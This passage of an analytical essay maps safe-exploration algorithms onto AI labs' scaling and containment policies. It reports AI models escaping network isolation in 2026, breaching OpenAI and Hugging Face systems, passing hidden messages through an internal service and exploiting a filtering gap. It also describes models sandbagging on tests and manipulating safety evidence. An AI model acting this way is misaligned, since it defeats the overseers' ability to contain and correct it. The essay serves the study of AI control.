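CPO changes the policy in small steps. The agent can't measure the cost of a new policy before using it, so it estimates how much costlier the new policy's actions would be in the states it has visited under the current one. This estimate ignores that a different policy will lead to different states, but the error is small if the two policies behave alike. CPO therefore picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is at most D and whose average difference from the current policy is at most η.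 The difference is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

Even if the estimates are exact, the new policy can exceed the limit. Achiam and colleagues prove that

J(new policy) ≤ D + √(2η)·γ·A/(1 − γ)².

Here A is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, from letting the new policy choose a single action. The possible excess is proportional to √η, so halving it requires dividing η by four.

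Suppose that each unsafe step costs 1, γ is 0.99 and η is 0.01. The discounted total cost is then at most 100, and the bound on the excess is about 1,400·A, or 14 if A is 0.01. If A is above about 0.07, the bound exceeds 100 and so guarantees nothing. The agent can't simply measure A, because A also covers states the agent has never visited. SafeOpt's user likewise can't determine the Lipschitz constant from the data.

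However, this bound is smooth because it uses expectations, not because it assumes a smooth environment. Suppose that one step takes a robot over a cliff. Safety then changes abruptly with the robot's position, but if a new policy takes that step once in a thousand runs, the expected cost rises by only a thousandth of the cost of the fall. As long as costs are finite, a small change in action probabilities can change the expected cost only slightly. CPO can therefore work where safety changes abruptly between states, but only because its guarantee allows the robot to fall occasionally.

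By the same reasoning, an agent can explore without assuming any smoothness. Suppose a known policy has an expected cost of 2, the limit on expected cost is 3, and the worst possible run has a cost of 100. If the agent follows the known policy on 99 per cent of runs and tries something completely unknown on the other 1 per cent, its expected cost is at most 2.98.

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots, including a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In one task, the robots earned reward for running in a wide circle but incurred a cost for leaving a smaller safe area. CPO kept the cost close to the limit throughout training. A standard alternative, which gradually raises or lowers the penalty for costs, usually ended with an acceptable policy but exceeded the limit during training. Results with a fixed penalty depended heavily on its size. With a penalty of 1, the ant incurred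 very high costs, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

The tested version of CPO differs slightly from the one in the theorem. A related update would guarantee that every policy meets the limit, but its steps would be too small to be practical. CPO takes larger steps, replaces the cost and the divergence with simpler approximations, and works from a limited sample of runs. When a policy ends up outside the limit, a recovery step changes it purely to reduce cost. In the tests, adding the estimated probability of soon entering an unsafe state tightened the constraint and almost completely made up for the approximation errors. A successor, C-TRPO, measures the distance between policies in a way that depends on the constraint, which makes updates cautious near the limit. C-TRPO still needs a recovery step when the current policy is unsafe, according to *CSPO* (2026).

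### When harms do not average out

A limit on expected damage only loosely limits the damage in any single run. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates this with an agent that can, at each step, either stop or take an action that brings one unit of reward and one of damage. If the expected damage may be at most 5, the best policy continues with a probability of 5/6 each time. One run in six then has no damage, but more than one in eight has over 10 units. If the limit of 5 must hold with probability one, the best policy takes the damaging action exactly five times and then stops, so its expected damage is also 5.

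*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists this probability-one limit on total cost as a separate problem. Another formulation requires the agent to stay within a safe set of states for a whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a limit on expected cost can imply this condition, but the two aren't equivalent. For example, if the expected number of unsafe steps per run is at most 0.01, at most 1 per cent of runs can contain an unsafe step. The reverse doesn't hold, because each unsafe run might contain thousands of unsafe steps.

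*SB-TRPO* (2025) argues that if an agent must never enter an unsafe state, the only correct limit on expected cost is zero. Costs can't be negative, so the expected cost is zero only if an unsafe event has zero probability. Any higher limit permits some violations and, in the paper's view, relies on an arbitrary notion of acceptable risk. With a limit of zero, the agent in the earlier example could no longer spend 1 per cent of its runs on something unknown.

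Averaging can also hide harm across the whole of training. Suppose the limit is 10 units of harm per episode and the agent alternates between policies with expected harm of 5 and 15. After 1,000 episodes, the total violation is zero if good episodes can cancel bad ones (the weak measure) and 2,500 if they can't (the strong measure). *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) argues for the strong measure because later good performance can't undo mechanical stress on a power grid or a severe error in automated anaesthesia.

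FlexDOME, an algorithm by Zuo and colleagues, aims for a stricter limit than the real one. The extra margin is large at first, when the agent has little data, and shrinks as the agent learns. The algorithm also discourages abrupt changes of policy, because oscillations could exceed the margin. Zuo and colleagues prove that the total strong violation stays nearly constant however many episodes T the agent runs, and that the policy settles near the best one. Earlier methods whose policies also settle had bounds on violation that grew as T^(6/7) or faster.

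In exchange, FlexDOME has a weaker bound on lost reward, which grows as T^(5/6), while some methods with larger violations achieve √T. For a million episodes, these are 100,000 and 1,000, before constants. FlexDOME's total violation is nearly constant but still above zero. The algorithm assumes that a safe policy exists with some room to spare but doesn't need to know one in advance, so it may well break the limit while looking for one. This guarantee is adequate for wear on a grid, but less so for anaesthesia, where one early violation could kill the patient.

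*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) does not let lower cost at one step offset excess cost at another, even within an episode. It too allows violations during exploration and limits their total size.

To meet a limit from the first episode, the agent must already know a policy that meets it with a margin, just as SafeOpt needs a seed set. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) gives an algorithm that meets the expected-cost limit in every episode. The main term of its regret bound is proportional to 1/d, where d is the known policy's margin, compared with 1/d² in an earlier result. A margin ten times smaller therefore makes this term ten times larger, rather than a hundred times.

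Smoothness assumptions are needed again when the states are continuous and the agent must be safe in every episode. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) assumes that the system's dynamics, rewards and costs are Lipschitz continuous with known constants, and that the dynamics have a known norm bound. Despite the progress on cumulative measures, the theory still needs the same two kinds of number that cause trouble for SafeOpt users.

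### Moves that cannot be undone

Most exploration algorithms assume that a Markov decision process is ergodic, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. In such an environment, as *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) puts it, "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". This isn't true for a crashed helicopter or a skier who has gone down into a valley with no lift. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require the explorer to preserve its ability to return. A policy is safe at level 0.9, for instance, if an explorer recalled at a random time could get home with probability at least 0.9.

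This definition applies to whole policies because, as they show, labelling individual states or actions as safe isn't enough. An action with a small risk of breakdown may be acceptable once but not if the agent repeats it forever. The agent must also know which way to go back. Suppose it knows that one of two paths leads home and the other is a dead end, but not which is which. A return route exists in either case, but the agent has only an even chance of picking it.

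Determining whether a policy exists that meets a given safety level is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in general. Moldovan and Abbeel instead calculate a lower bound on the probability of return and require that bound to be high enough. The explorer may then reject some safe policies, but the guarantee holds if its beliefs about the environment are right.

Moldovan and Abbeel simulated a rover on a two-kilometre by one-kilometre map of Mars. The rover could go down steep slopes but not back up them. With no safety requirement, it soon got stuck in a crater and reduced the uncertainty of its map by 3,214 units. At safety levels of 0.98, 0.90 and 0.70, the reductions were 7,680, 12,660 and 35,975. Some caution therefore helped exploration as well as safety, though of these three levels, the rover learned more at the lower ones. The rover could measure terrain from a distance,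 and Moldovan and Abbeel consider being able to learn about places before going there critical for safety.

Being able to return doesn't mean that the explorer does no harm on the way. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combine the two requirements in an algorithm called SafeMDP. It extends SafeOpt to an agent that has to travel between the options it tests. The agent may add a state to its safe set only if the state meets three conditions:

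- Its safety is above the threshold, according to the Lipschitz rule.
- The agent can reach it in one move from the current safe set.
- The agent can get back from it to the current safe set, passing only through states it has certified as safe.

The theorem has the same conditions as SafeOpt's, and also requires that the agent can travel safely between any two states in the seed set. With high probability, the agent then never enters an unsafe state, never gets stuck, and eventually explores everything it can safely reach, to within a chosen accuracy.

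Their experiment used a similar rover on a smaller area of Mars, with a hill too steep to climb and a crater it couldn't leave once inside. SafeMDP explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move. Without the return condition, the rover avoided steep slopes but soon reached a place where it had no safe move. With the return condition but no safety threshold, the algorithm treated all terrain as passable, and the rover crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe climb. Like the quadrotor researchers, Turchetta and colleagues used a fixed confidence parameter, so the theorem did not cover these runs.

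SafeMDP is designed for a finite set of states and simple moves. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to continuous systems such as cars, which can't stop or turn instantly. Before each measurement, the algorithm plans a complete trajectory to the location and back to a region known to be safe. The number of measurements it needs no longer depends on how finely the user divides up the space. The method still assumes known dynamics, a smooth constraint and a safe starting region.

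### Asking for help instead of trying

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that has no safe region to start from and can't undo its errors. Such an agent can't tell a good untried action from a disastrous one, so the paper adds a mentor who, when asked, shows the agent what to do in the current state. The agent then learns about dangerous actions without trying them.

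At each step, the agent works out what it would do without help. It then looks for an earlier state, within a certain distance of the current one, in which the mentor chose that same action. If it finds one, it takes the action, and otherwise it asks the mentor. Plaut and colleagues treat the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe as the product of the chances at every step. If each step is 99.9 per cent safe, the chance of surviving 1,000 steps is only 37 per cent. The agent must therefore take less risk per step the longer it will run.

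They prove that, as the number of steps T grows, the agent's total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the fraction of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero. The bound on the number of questions grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. For a million steps, ignoring constants, the bound is about 32,000 questions with one dimension and 530,000 with ten.

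Even with a mentor, the agent has to assume that an action the mentor recommends in one state is nearly as safe in a similar state, with an error of at most L times the distance between them. Without this smoothness assumption, avoiding catastrophe is impossible. The agent doesn't need to know L, which is an advantage over SafeOpt. But L appears in the bound on the extra risk, so without knowing L, no one can calculate the bound for a given number of steps. The guarantee is also only relative to the mentor, who must know what to do in situations that are new to the agent.

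### Which guarantee suits which harm

The choice between these guarantees depends mainly on whether later success can make up for a failure. A company can earn back lost revenue, but damage to a machine accumulates and a death is final. The choice also depends on whether the explorer can go back, which for an AI developer would mean withdrawing a model and undoing its effects.

| Guarantee | Example | What it relies on | Harm it suits |
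|---|---|---|---|
| Every trial is safe, with high probability | SafeOpt | A safe seed set and a known limit on how fast safety changes | Harm that a single trial can make permanent, such as a crash or a death |
| The running total never falls too far below a baseline | Conservative UCB | A floor under the result of any one trial | Losses that later gains can repay, such as lost revenue |
| Expected cost stays at or near a limit | CPO | Finite costs and small changes of policy | Frequent minor harms that matter only on average |
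| Total excess cost stays nearly constant, with no cancelling | FlexDOME | The existence of a policy that meets the limit with room to spare | Damage that builds up, such as stress on a power grid |
| The explorer can return, with a chosen probability | Moldovan and Abbeel's method | Sound beliefs about places it has not yet visited | Getting stuck, but not harm done on the way |
| Every trial is safe and the explorer can return | SafeMDP | SafeOpt's conditions and a known map of possible moves | Permanent harm and dead ends together |
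| The risk of catastrophe approaches a mentor's | Plaut and colleagues' method | A competent mentor, and similar states that call for similar actions | Catastrophes that an expert already knows how to avoid |

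## Which parts of these algorithms does stepwise AI scaling have?

Stepwise AI scaling has counterparts to most parts of SafeOpt. A developer starts from models already in use, trains a stronger one, tests it, and compares the results with thresholds it published beforehand. But the developer lacks the numbers needed for a guarantee like SafeOpt's.

| Part of SafeOpt | Counterpart in AI scaling | Main difference |
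|---|---|---|
| Seed set | Models already in use | They may have been safe mainly because they were weak |
| Trial | Training, using or releasing the next model | One trial lasts for months and can do harm at several stages |
| Measurement | Tests of a model's abilities and behaviour | A test can miss abilities that the model has |
| Safety threshold h | The most risk that may remain once safeguards are in place | Developers describe the acceptable level in words |
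| Expansion rule | A company's review of whether to proceed | People decide, without a formula |
| Lipschitz constant L | None | No developer has justified a limit on how fast safety can change |
| Failure probability δ | None | No developer states what chance of failure it accepts |

### The seed set and the trial

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling severe risks, explains that OpenAI considered its existing models safe to deploy because, even without safeguards, they weren't capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The quadrotor's first controller was safe because it kept the drone stable, and neighbouring controllers also kept it stable. Models that are safe because they are weak make an awkward seed set, since each step in capability removes some of that weakness. By September 2026, OpenAI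 had concluded in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

An option that enters SafeOpt's safe set stays there, because f is fixed and the bounds never loosen. But a released model can become more dangerous without further training if users find better ways to direct it or connect it to new tools. OpenAI therefore reassesses an existing model when the conditions of its use change significantly, for example when it lets customers fine-tune the model or releases the weights.

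The developer's option thus includes safeguards and exposure as well as a model. We could write its safety as f(x, s, e), where x is the model's capability, s is the strength of the safeguards around it, and e is its exposure, meaning how many people and systems it can affect. SafeOpt's explorer chooses x but can't change the safety at that point, whereas a developer can also raise f by strengthening s or reducing e. Amodei (2026) makes a similar point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll.

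This extra freedom helps the developer but makes the record of earlier models harder to use. A weaker model with light safeguards and a million users may differ from its successor in all three respects, and its good record doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Evaluations and thresholds

OpenAI runs automated tests before every release the framework covers, and it decides in advance which scores suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. It can then order slower investigations, such as laboratory studies or expert attempts to misuse the model. To estimate what a skilled attacker could achieve, the testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best tools available. Even so, OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

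Capability tests give a lower bound on a model's dangerous capability, but SafeOpt would require an upper bound. It certifies an option using the lowest safety value consistent with the evidence, and if greater dangerous capability means less safety, that value corresponds to the highest capability the model might have. A model that completes 30 of 100 hacking tasks might complete 60 with better tools, and the test does not measure how large the difference could be. LoSBO can tolerate measurement error, but only if the explorer knows the maximum size of that error, E. A model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms would increase the error further. One response OpenAI lists for such a model is to replace the test result with a conservative upper bound, as SafeOpt would require.

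A capability threshold is a value of x at which the developer must increase s, so it differs from the safety threshold h. OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology if it gives meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering process without human help. OpenAI can release a High model only after putting safeguards in place. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development.

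The closest counterpart to h is the amount of risk that may remain after that. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, by which it means harm that kills or seriously injures people in the thousands, or costs the economy several hundred billion dollars. It doesn't give a number for the acceptable probability of such harm. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety at each capability threshold. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons, the argument should show that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

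SafeOpt's user also fixes h before the first trial. In 2025, OpenAI's rule for a Critical model was to halt further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI began the rewrite in August 2026, as Astra neared the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI considered its original framework, written largely in 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. A developer that sets its standard late can use better evidence, but by then it has a nearly finished model, which gives it a reason to choose a standard that the model can meet.

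### Who may proceed, and when

The first version of Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023, came closer to an algorithm. Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It committed to testing for the next level of dangerous capability after every fourfold increase, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. It also aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the warning level in its tests and the point of danger. A model that fell just short of the warning level at one test would have at most four times as much effective compute at the next, which would still leave it a factor of 1.5 below the point of danger.

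This calculation resembles the Lipschitz rule, with the sixfold buffer in place of the margin divided by L. It works only if dangerous abilities never appear within the buffer after the warning signs. Anthropic chose the buffer without deriving it from a known limit on the rate of change.

Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The September 2025 version relies on early-warning tests for a list of "critical capability levels". Before releasing a model that reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the model is safe enough.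 For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, it extends this review to large-scale internal use.

Anthropic's current policy gives its decision-makers more discretion. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It instead publishes Risk Reports, which assess a model's capabilities, the ways it could cause harm and the protections in place, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. In separate roadmaps, it sets goals that it grades itself against but doesn't treat as hard commitments. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and suggests that third parties should eventually judge the assessments.

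Observers disagreed about Anthropic's move to version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. GovAI thinks that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The older rule could have been wrong about when danger would appear, but it was specific enough that someone with access to the training records could have checked whether the company had followed it. It is harder to check whether a company has met a standard of strong argument.

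At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the test results and can conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, has not crossed it, or needs more study. OpenAI describes the group's decision as a holistic judgment on all available evidence. The group sends its recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

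One of OpenAI's rules does depend on how similar a new model is to a tested one. If a model has not crossed the High threshold, OpenAI will ordinarily require no additional safety measures for versions that it fine-tunes, compresses or distils from that model, unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability. Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one. SafeOpt also infers the safety of untested options from similar tested ones, but OpenAI does not specify how similar a version must be for the inference to hold.

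OpenAI has since begun to apply more formal arguments to training itself. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a goal to work towards. The paper says that the "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability" makes it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. In terms of safe exploration, evidence from one level may not carry over to the next.

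### Why the missing numbers matter

None of the frameworks puts safety on a numerical scale, so a developer cannot say that one model has a margin of 4 or that the next has a margin of 2. Without a margin, the developer can't calculate a safe step even if it knows L. With a margin, somebody would still have to justify a value of L. Fiedler and colleagues thought engineers could at least reason about how sensitive a machine is to its settings, but there is no comparable account of how sensitive a model's safety is to its training.

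The quadrotor researchers also departed from their theorem, but they had a numerical measure of performance and risked only a small drone.

Stepwise AI scaling also lacks δ, SafeOpt's limit on the probability of an unsafe trial over the whole series. A developer that reviews each model separately and accepts those whose risk seems low does not limit the total risk. If every new model carried an independent 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance over 20 models would be about 18 per cent. To keep the total at 1 per cent, the developer would have to reduce the risk to about 0.05 per cent per model. Current tests can't distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a 0.05 per cent risk, so a developer that wrote δ into its policy would still lack evidence that it was meeting the limit.

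### From sealed training to release

Developers can test a new model more gradually than SafeOpt can test new drone settings. A drone either flies with the new settings or doesn't, but a company can train a model in isolation, then let its staff use it, and only later release it. Along each path, x stays roughly the same while the developer gradually increases e.

OpenAI set out such a process on 18 November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A detailed Japanese press account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes three stages, with a safety review of the model and its safeguards before each move to the next.

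| Stage | Who and what the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments for training and testing | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, the internet, internal messages, source code and infrastructure | Alignment, filters that block dangerous requests, and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations | Alignment, the same kind of filters, and investigation after the fact |

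An aligned model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it trains frontier models without a live internet connection and has teams of its strongest models try to break through the barriers. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher's program has no off switch.

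Before staff use a model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests whether it tries to evade restrictions and replays records of past programming tasks to see how it behaves. Internal use then provides evidence that isolated tests cannot, and the company reviews the alerts from this stage before deciding on a release. After release, it can still limit dangerous abilities to vetted users, such as cyber defenders. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent of its compute.

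All of this assumes that the first stage is safe for any model the developer might train. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around the controls that cut them off from the internet. They compromised part of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main participant was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. It wrote files to an internal software service, and agents that should have been isolated from each other used that service to exchange messages. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI concluded from this that isolation alone cannot contain highly capable models. In the notation above, f(x, s, e) can fall below h as x grows, even at the lowest exposure the developer can arrange.

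Exposure also doesn't always increase from one stage to the next. Research can involve more agents than ordinary use. OpenAI's example is 10,000 agents working together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Legal obligations often focus on a later stage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, covers the company's released models. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that come from circumventing oversight.

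### The pauses and delays of 2026

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest model for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It paused again after a smaller breach on 20 September. An agent in training was supposed to answer research questions from a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the domain name filtering and sent a question to an outside chatbot.

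The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), so the run continued until someone stopped it manually two and a half hours later. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as explaining that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model could in fact reach the internet, and monitoring did detect it, but the detection did not lead to a prompt stop.

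OpenAI suspended training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October, added barriers in two independent layers, and tested the system again. It abandoned the training run that had produced the breach and planned a fresh one. This is one of the clearest cases of a developer behaving like a safe explorer, because OpenAI found that a condition of its argument was false and stopped expanding until it had repaired the fault. SafeOpt has no procedure for discovering that its Lipschitz constant L is wrong. However, OpenAI learned of the gap only because a model went through it, and the harm happened to be slight.

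Anthropic described its own delay as a precaution and said no incident had prompted it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks and would extend the delay if necessary. Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage of the CEO's essay that explains the delay: Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation than it had at the time. In effect, the company decided that it could not yet certify the next option, and set out to raise s before increasing x. One reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one pretraining run and would use the computers for later phases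 of training anyway. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement, though evaluators working inside the company might be able to.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier. Until the wait ends, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, to keep AI systems from building ever stronger successors without human understanding.

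Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group expects the six-week delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though it thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so any improvements it finds can go into the model when training begins. The delay may even make the next step larger, because unused progress accumulates. Researchers call this accumulated progress an overhang.

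The waiting period has more effect if every new model has to go through it, because it slows the cycle in which each model helps to build the next. Over the whole transition, a 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A 60- to 90-day wait would postpone them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. These figures are medians of wide distributions, and they don't measure how much the wait reduces risk. Six weeks may still be valuable if a company uses them to protect its model weights from theft.

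Lifland wants a much longer pause. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align AI far more capable than people, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. No American company leads its Chinese rivals by that much. He would therefore stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China's government were determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it.

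Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. He believes developers can build AI safely, says Anthropic would stop if it decided otherwise, and does not want authoritarian states to build it first. The two also disagree about how much time would be enough. In his September essay, Amodei argued that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little, because models then could not deceive or act coherently in the world. Today's models can, and he thinks an extra year or two of studying them before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

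An explorer that stays inside its safe zone can keep learning for a while, but it eventually reaches the equilibrium Yang and colleagues describe, where further measurements there no longer help it expand. Similarly, a long pause is most useful if research on existing models keeps producing knowledge that applies to stronger ones. If that knowledge runs out early, the rest of the pause would still postpone the danger and give governments time to act, but it would do less to make the next step safe.

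The two men also differ over what should trigger a slowdown. Amodei would block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Lifland favours a cap on the computation that companies may use for AI research. He thinks disputed judgment calls are unavoidable given the present state of risk assessment. A cap limits the speed of progress without requiring anyone to certify a particular model, but it gives no assurance that the next model is safe.

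### Going back, and rivals who go ahead

SafeMDP lets an agent enter a new state only if it can return from there to states it knows are safe. AI developers can partly meet this condition by shutting down a run, abandoning a model or withdrawing it from customers. However, they can't recall weights that somebody has copied, or make people forget a training method or an attack that a model taught them. Users may also have trained their own models on the original model's answers, which is why OpenAI looks for signs of this after release.

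Withdrawal may be incomplete even inside the company. Anthropic notes that AI systems in wide use at a developer could influence how it trains their successors and could manipulate the evidence it uses to judge their safety. A company that goes back to an earlier model would then also have to check what the withdrawn one had affected. The *Preparedness Framework* tracks a capability only if the harm it threatens would be immediate or impossible to remedy. For such harms, a good average record is not an adequate guarantee, and returning to an earlier model would come too late.

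The algorithms also assume a single explorer. If a drone's operator stays inside the safe set, no one else will crash that drone. In AI, several companies explore at once, and the public bears the risk of all their trials. For this reason, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It commits to some of the stricter measures only if it is confident that its relevant competitors are taking them too.

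OpenAI has a similar provision, which allows it to lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must then announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Without these limits, each company could cite the other's last reduction to justify its own next one.

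A commenter on StanislavKrym's post explains the reasoning with illustrative numbers. If a company thinks that powerful AI has an 80 per cent chance of going well in its own hands and 60 per cent in a competitor's, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. The argument assumes that the company is safer than its rivals and that they will carry on if it stops, both of which are convenient for the company to believe. Several companies could each believe this and continue, even if all of them would prefer a joint halt.

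One benefit of having several explorers is that they can learn from each other's failures. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, and reported that similar but less severe incidents had occurred at Anthropic and elsewhere. He also hopes for a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices attract staff and customers, pushing other companies to adopt them.

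Neither company thinks setting a voluntary example is enough. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for developers to act collectively and for governments to change developers' incentives and make monitoring easier. Competition law complicates agreements between companies, and Amodei expects some forms of coordination to need government support. Until such coordination exists, a company that slows down alone can use only the lead it already has. In the passage StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei says this lead is rarely more than a few months between American developers and rarely more than 6 to 12 months over Chinese models.

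## In what units should a step in AI capability be measured?

The Lipschitz condition limits how much safety can change over a given distance, so a function can satisfy it under one measure of distance and not under another. An engineer tuning a dial can measure distance by the dial's setting, but an AI developer has to choose a coordinate for scale. That choice affects the value of the Lipschitz constant L and sometimes whether any such L exists.

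Suppose a model's safety falls by 1 with every tenfold increase in training computation. If the developer measures distance in the base-10 logarithm of computation, as Osogami does, L is 1 at every scale. If the developer instead counts operations in units of 10²⁴, safety falls by 1 over the 9 units from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ and by 1 again over the 90 units from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. A developer that took L from the first step would set it at 1/9 and allow for a fall of 10 over the second step, ten times the actual fall.

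Researchers often choose a scale that makes past progress look like a straight line. The evaluator METR, for example, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Epoch AI, a research group, takes the logarithm of this figure to make the trend roughly linear. On this scale, going from one hour to two counts the same as going from eight hours to sixteen, although the second step adds eight hours to what an agent can do between human checks. A straight line on a logarithmic chart may also be just the middle of an S-shaped curve. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* illustrates this with results on mathematics and programming benchmarks.

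Changing the scale stretches or compresses the distances between models but doesn't reduce them to zero. A coordinate causes a worse problem when it gives the same value to two models and one is much less safe than the other. The distance between them is then zero, so no finite L can satisfy the Lipschitz condition. An explorer using that coordinate would certify the less safe model from a test of the safer one, even if the safer one barely passed.

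### Computation

Developers know roughly how much computation a training run will take before it starts, so computation is a convenient measure of a step. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that lawmakers in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China had largely assumed that bigger pretraining runs would make AI more capable. By then companies were also getting gains from "reasoning" models, which use extra computation while running. A count of training operations leaves out this computation, an objection Osogami also raised.

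Better algorithms have further weakened the link between training compute and capability. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, often far fewer. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in any single training run.

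A developer with a good record at 10²⁵ operations could have trained any of these models in one permitted step under Osogami's illustrative tenfold limit. Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the legal threshold to 10²⁵. That would bring more models under the law, but a new model could still be far more capable than an old one trained with the same amount of computation.

Effective compute is meant to correct for this. If a new method needs 10²⁵ operations to reach a result that would have taken 4 × 10²⁵ with the old one, the developer multiplies the number of operations it used by four. The multiplier depends on which result is compared, and pretraining loss is a natural choice. Effective compute is then largely another way of expressing loss, and fails to capture the same things.

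### Calendar time and capability indices

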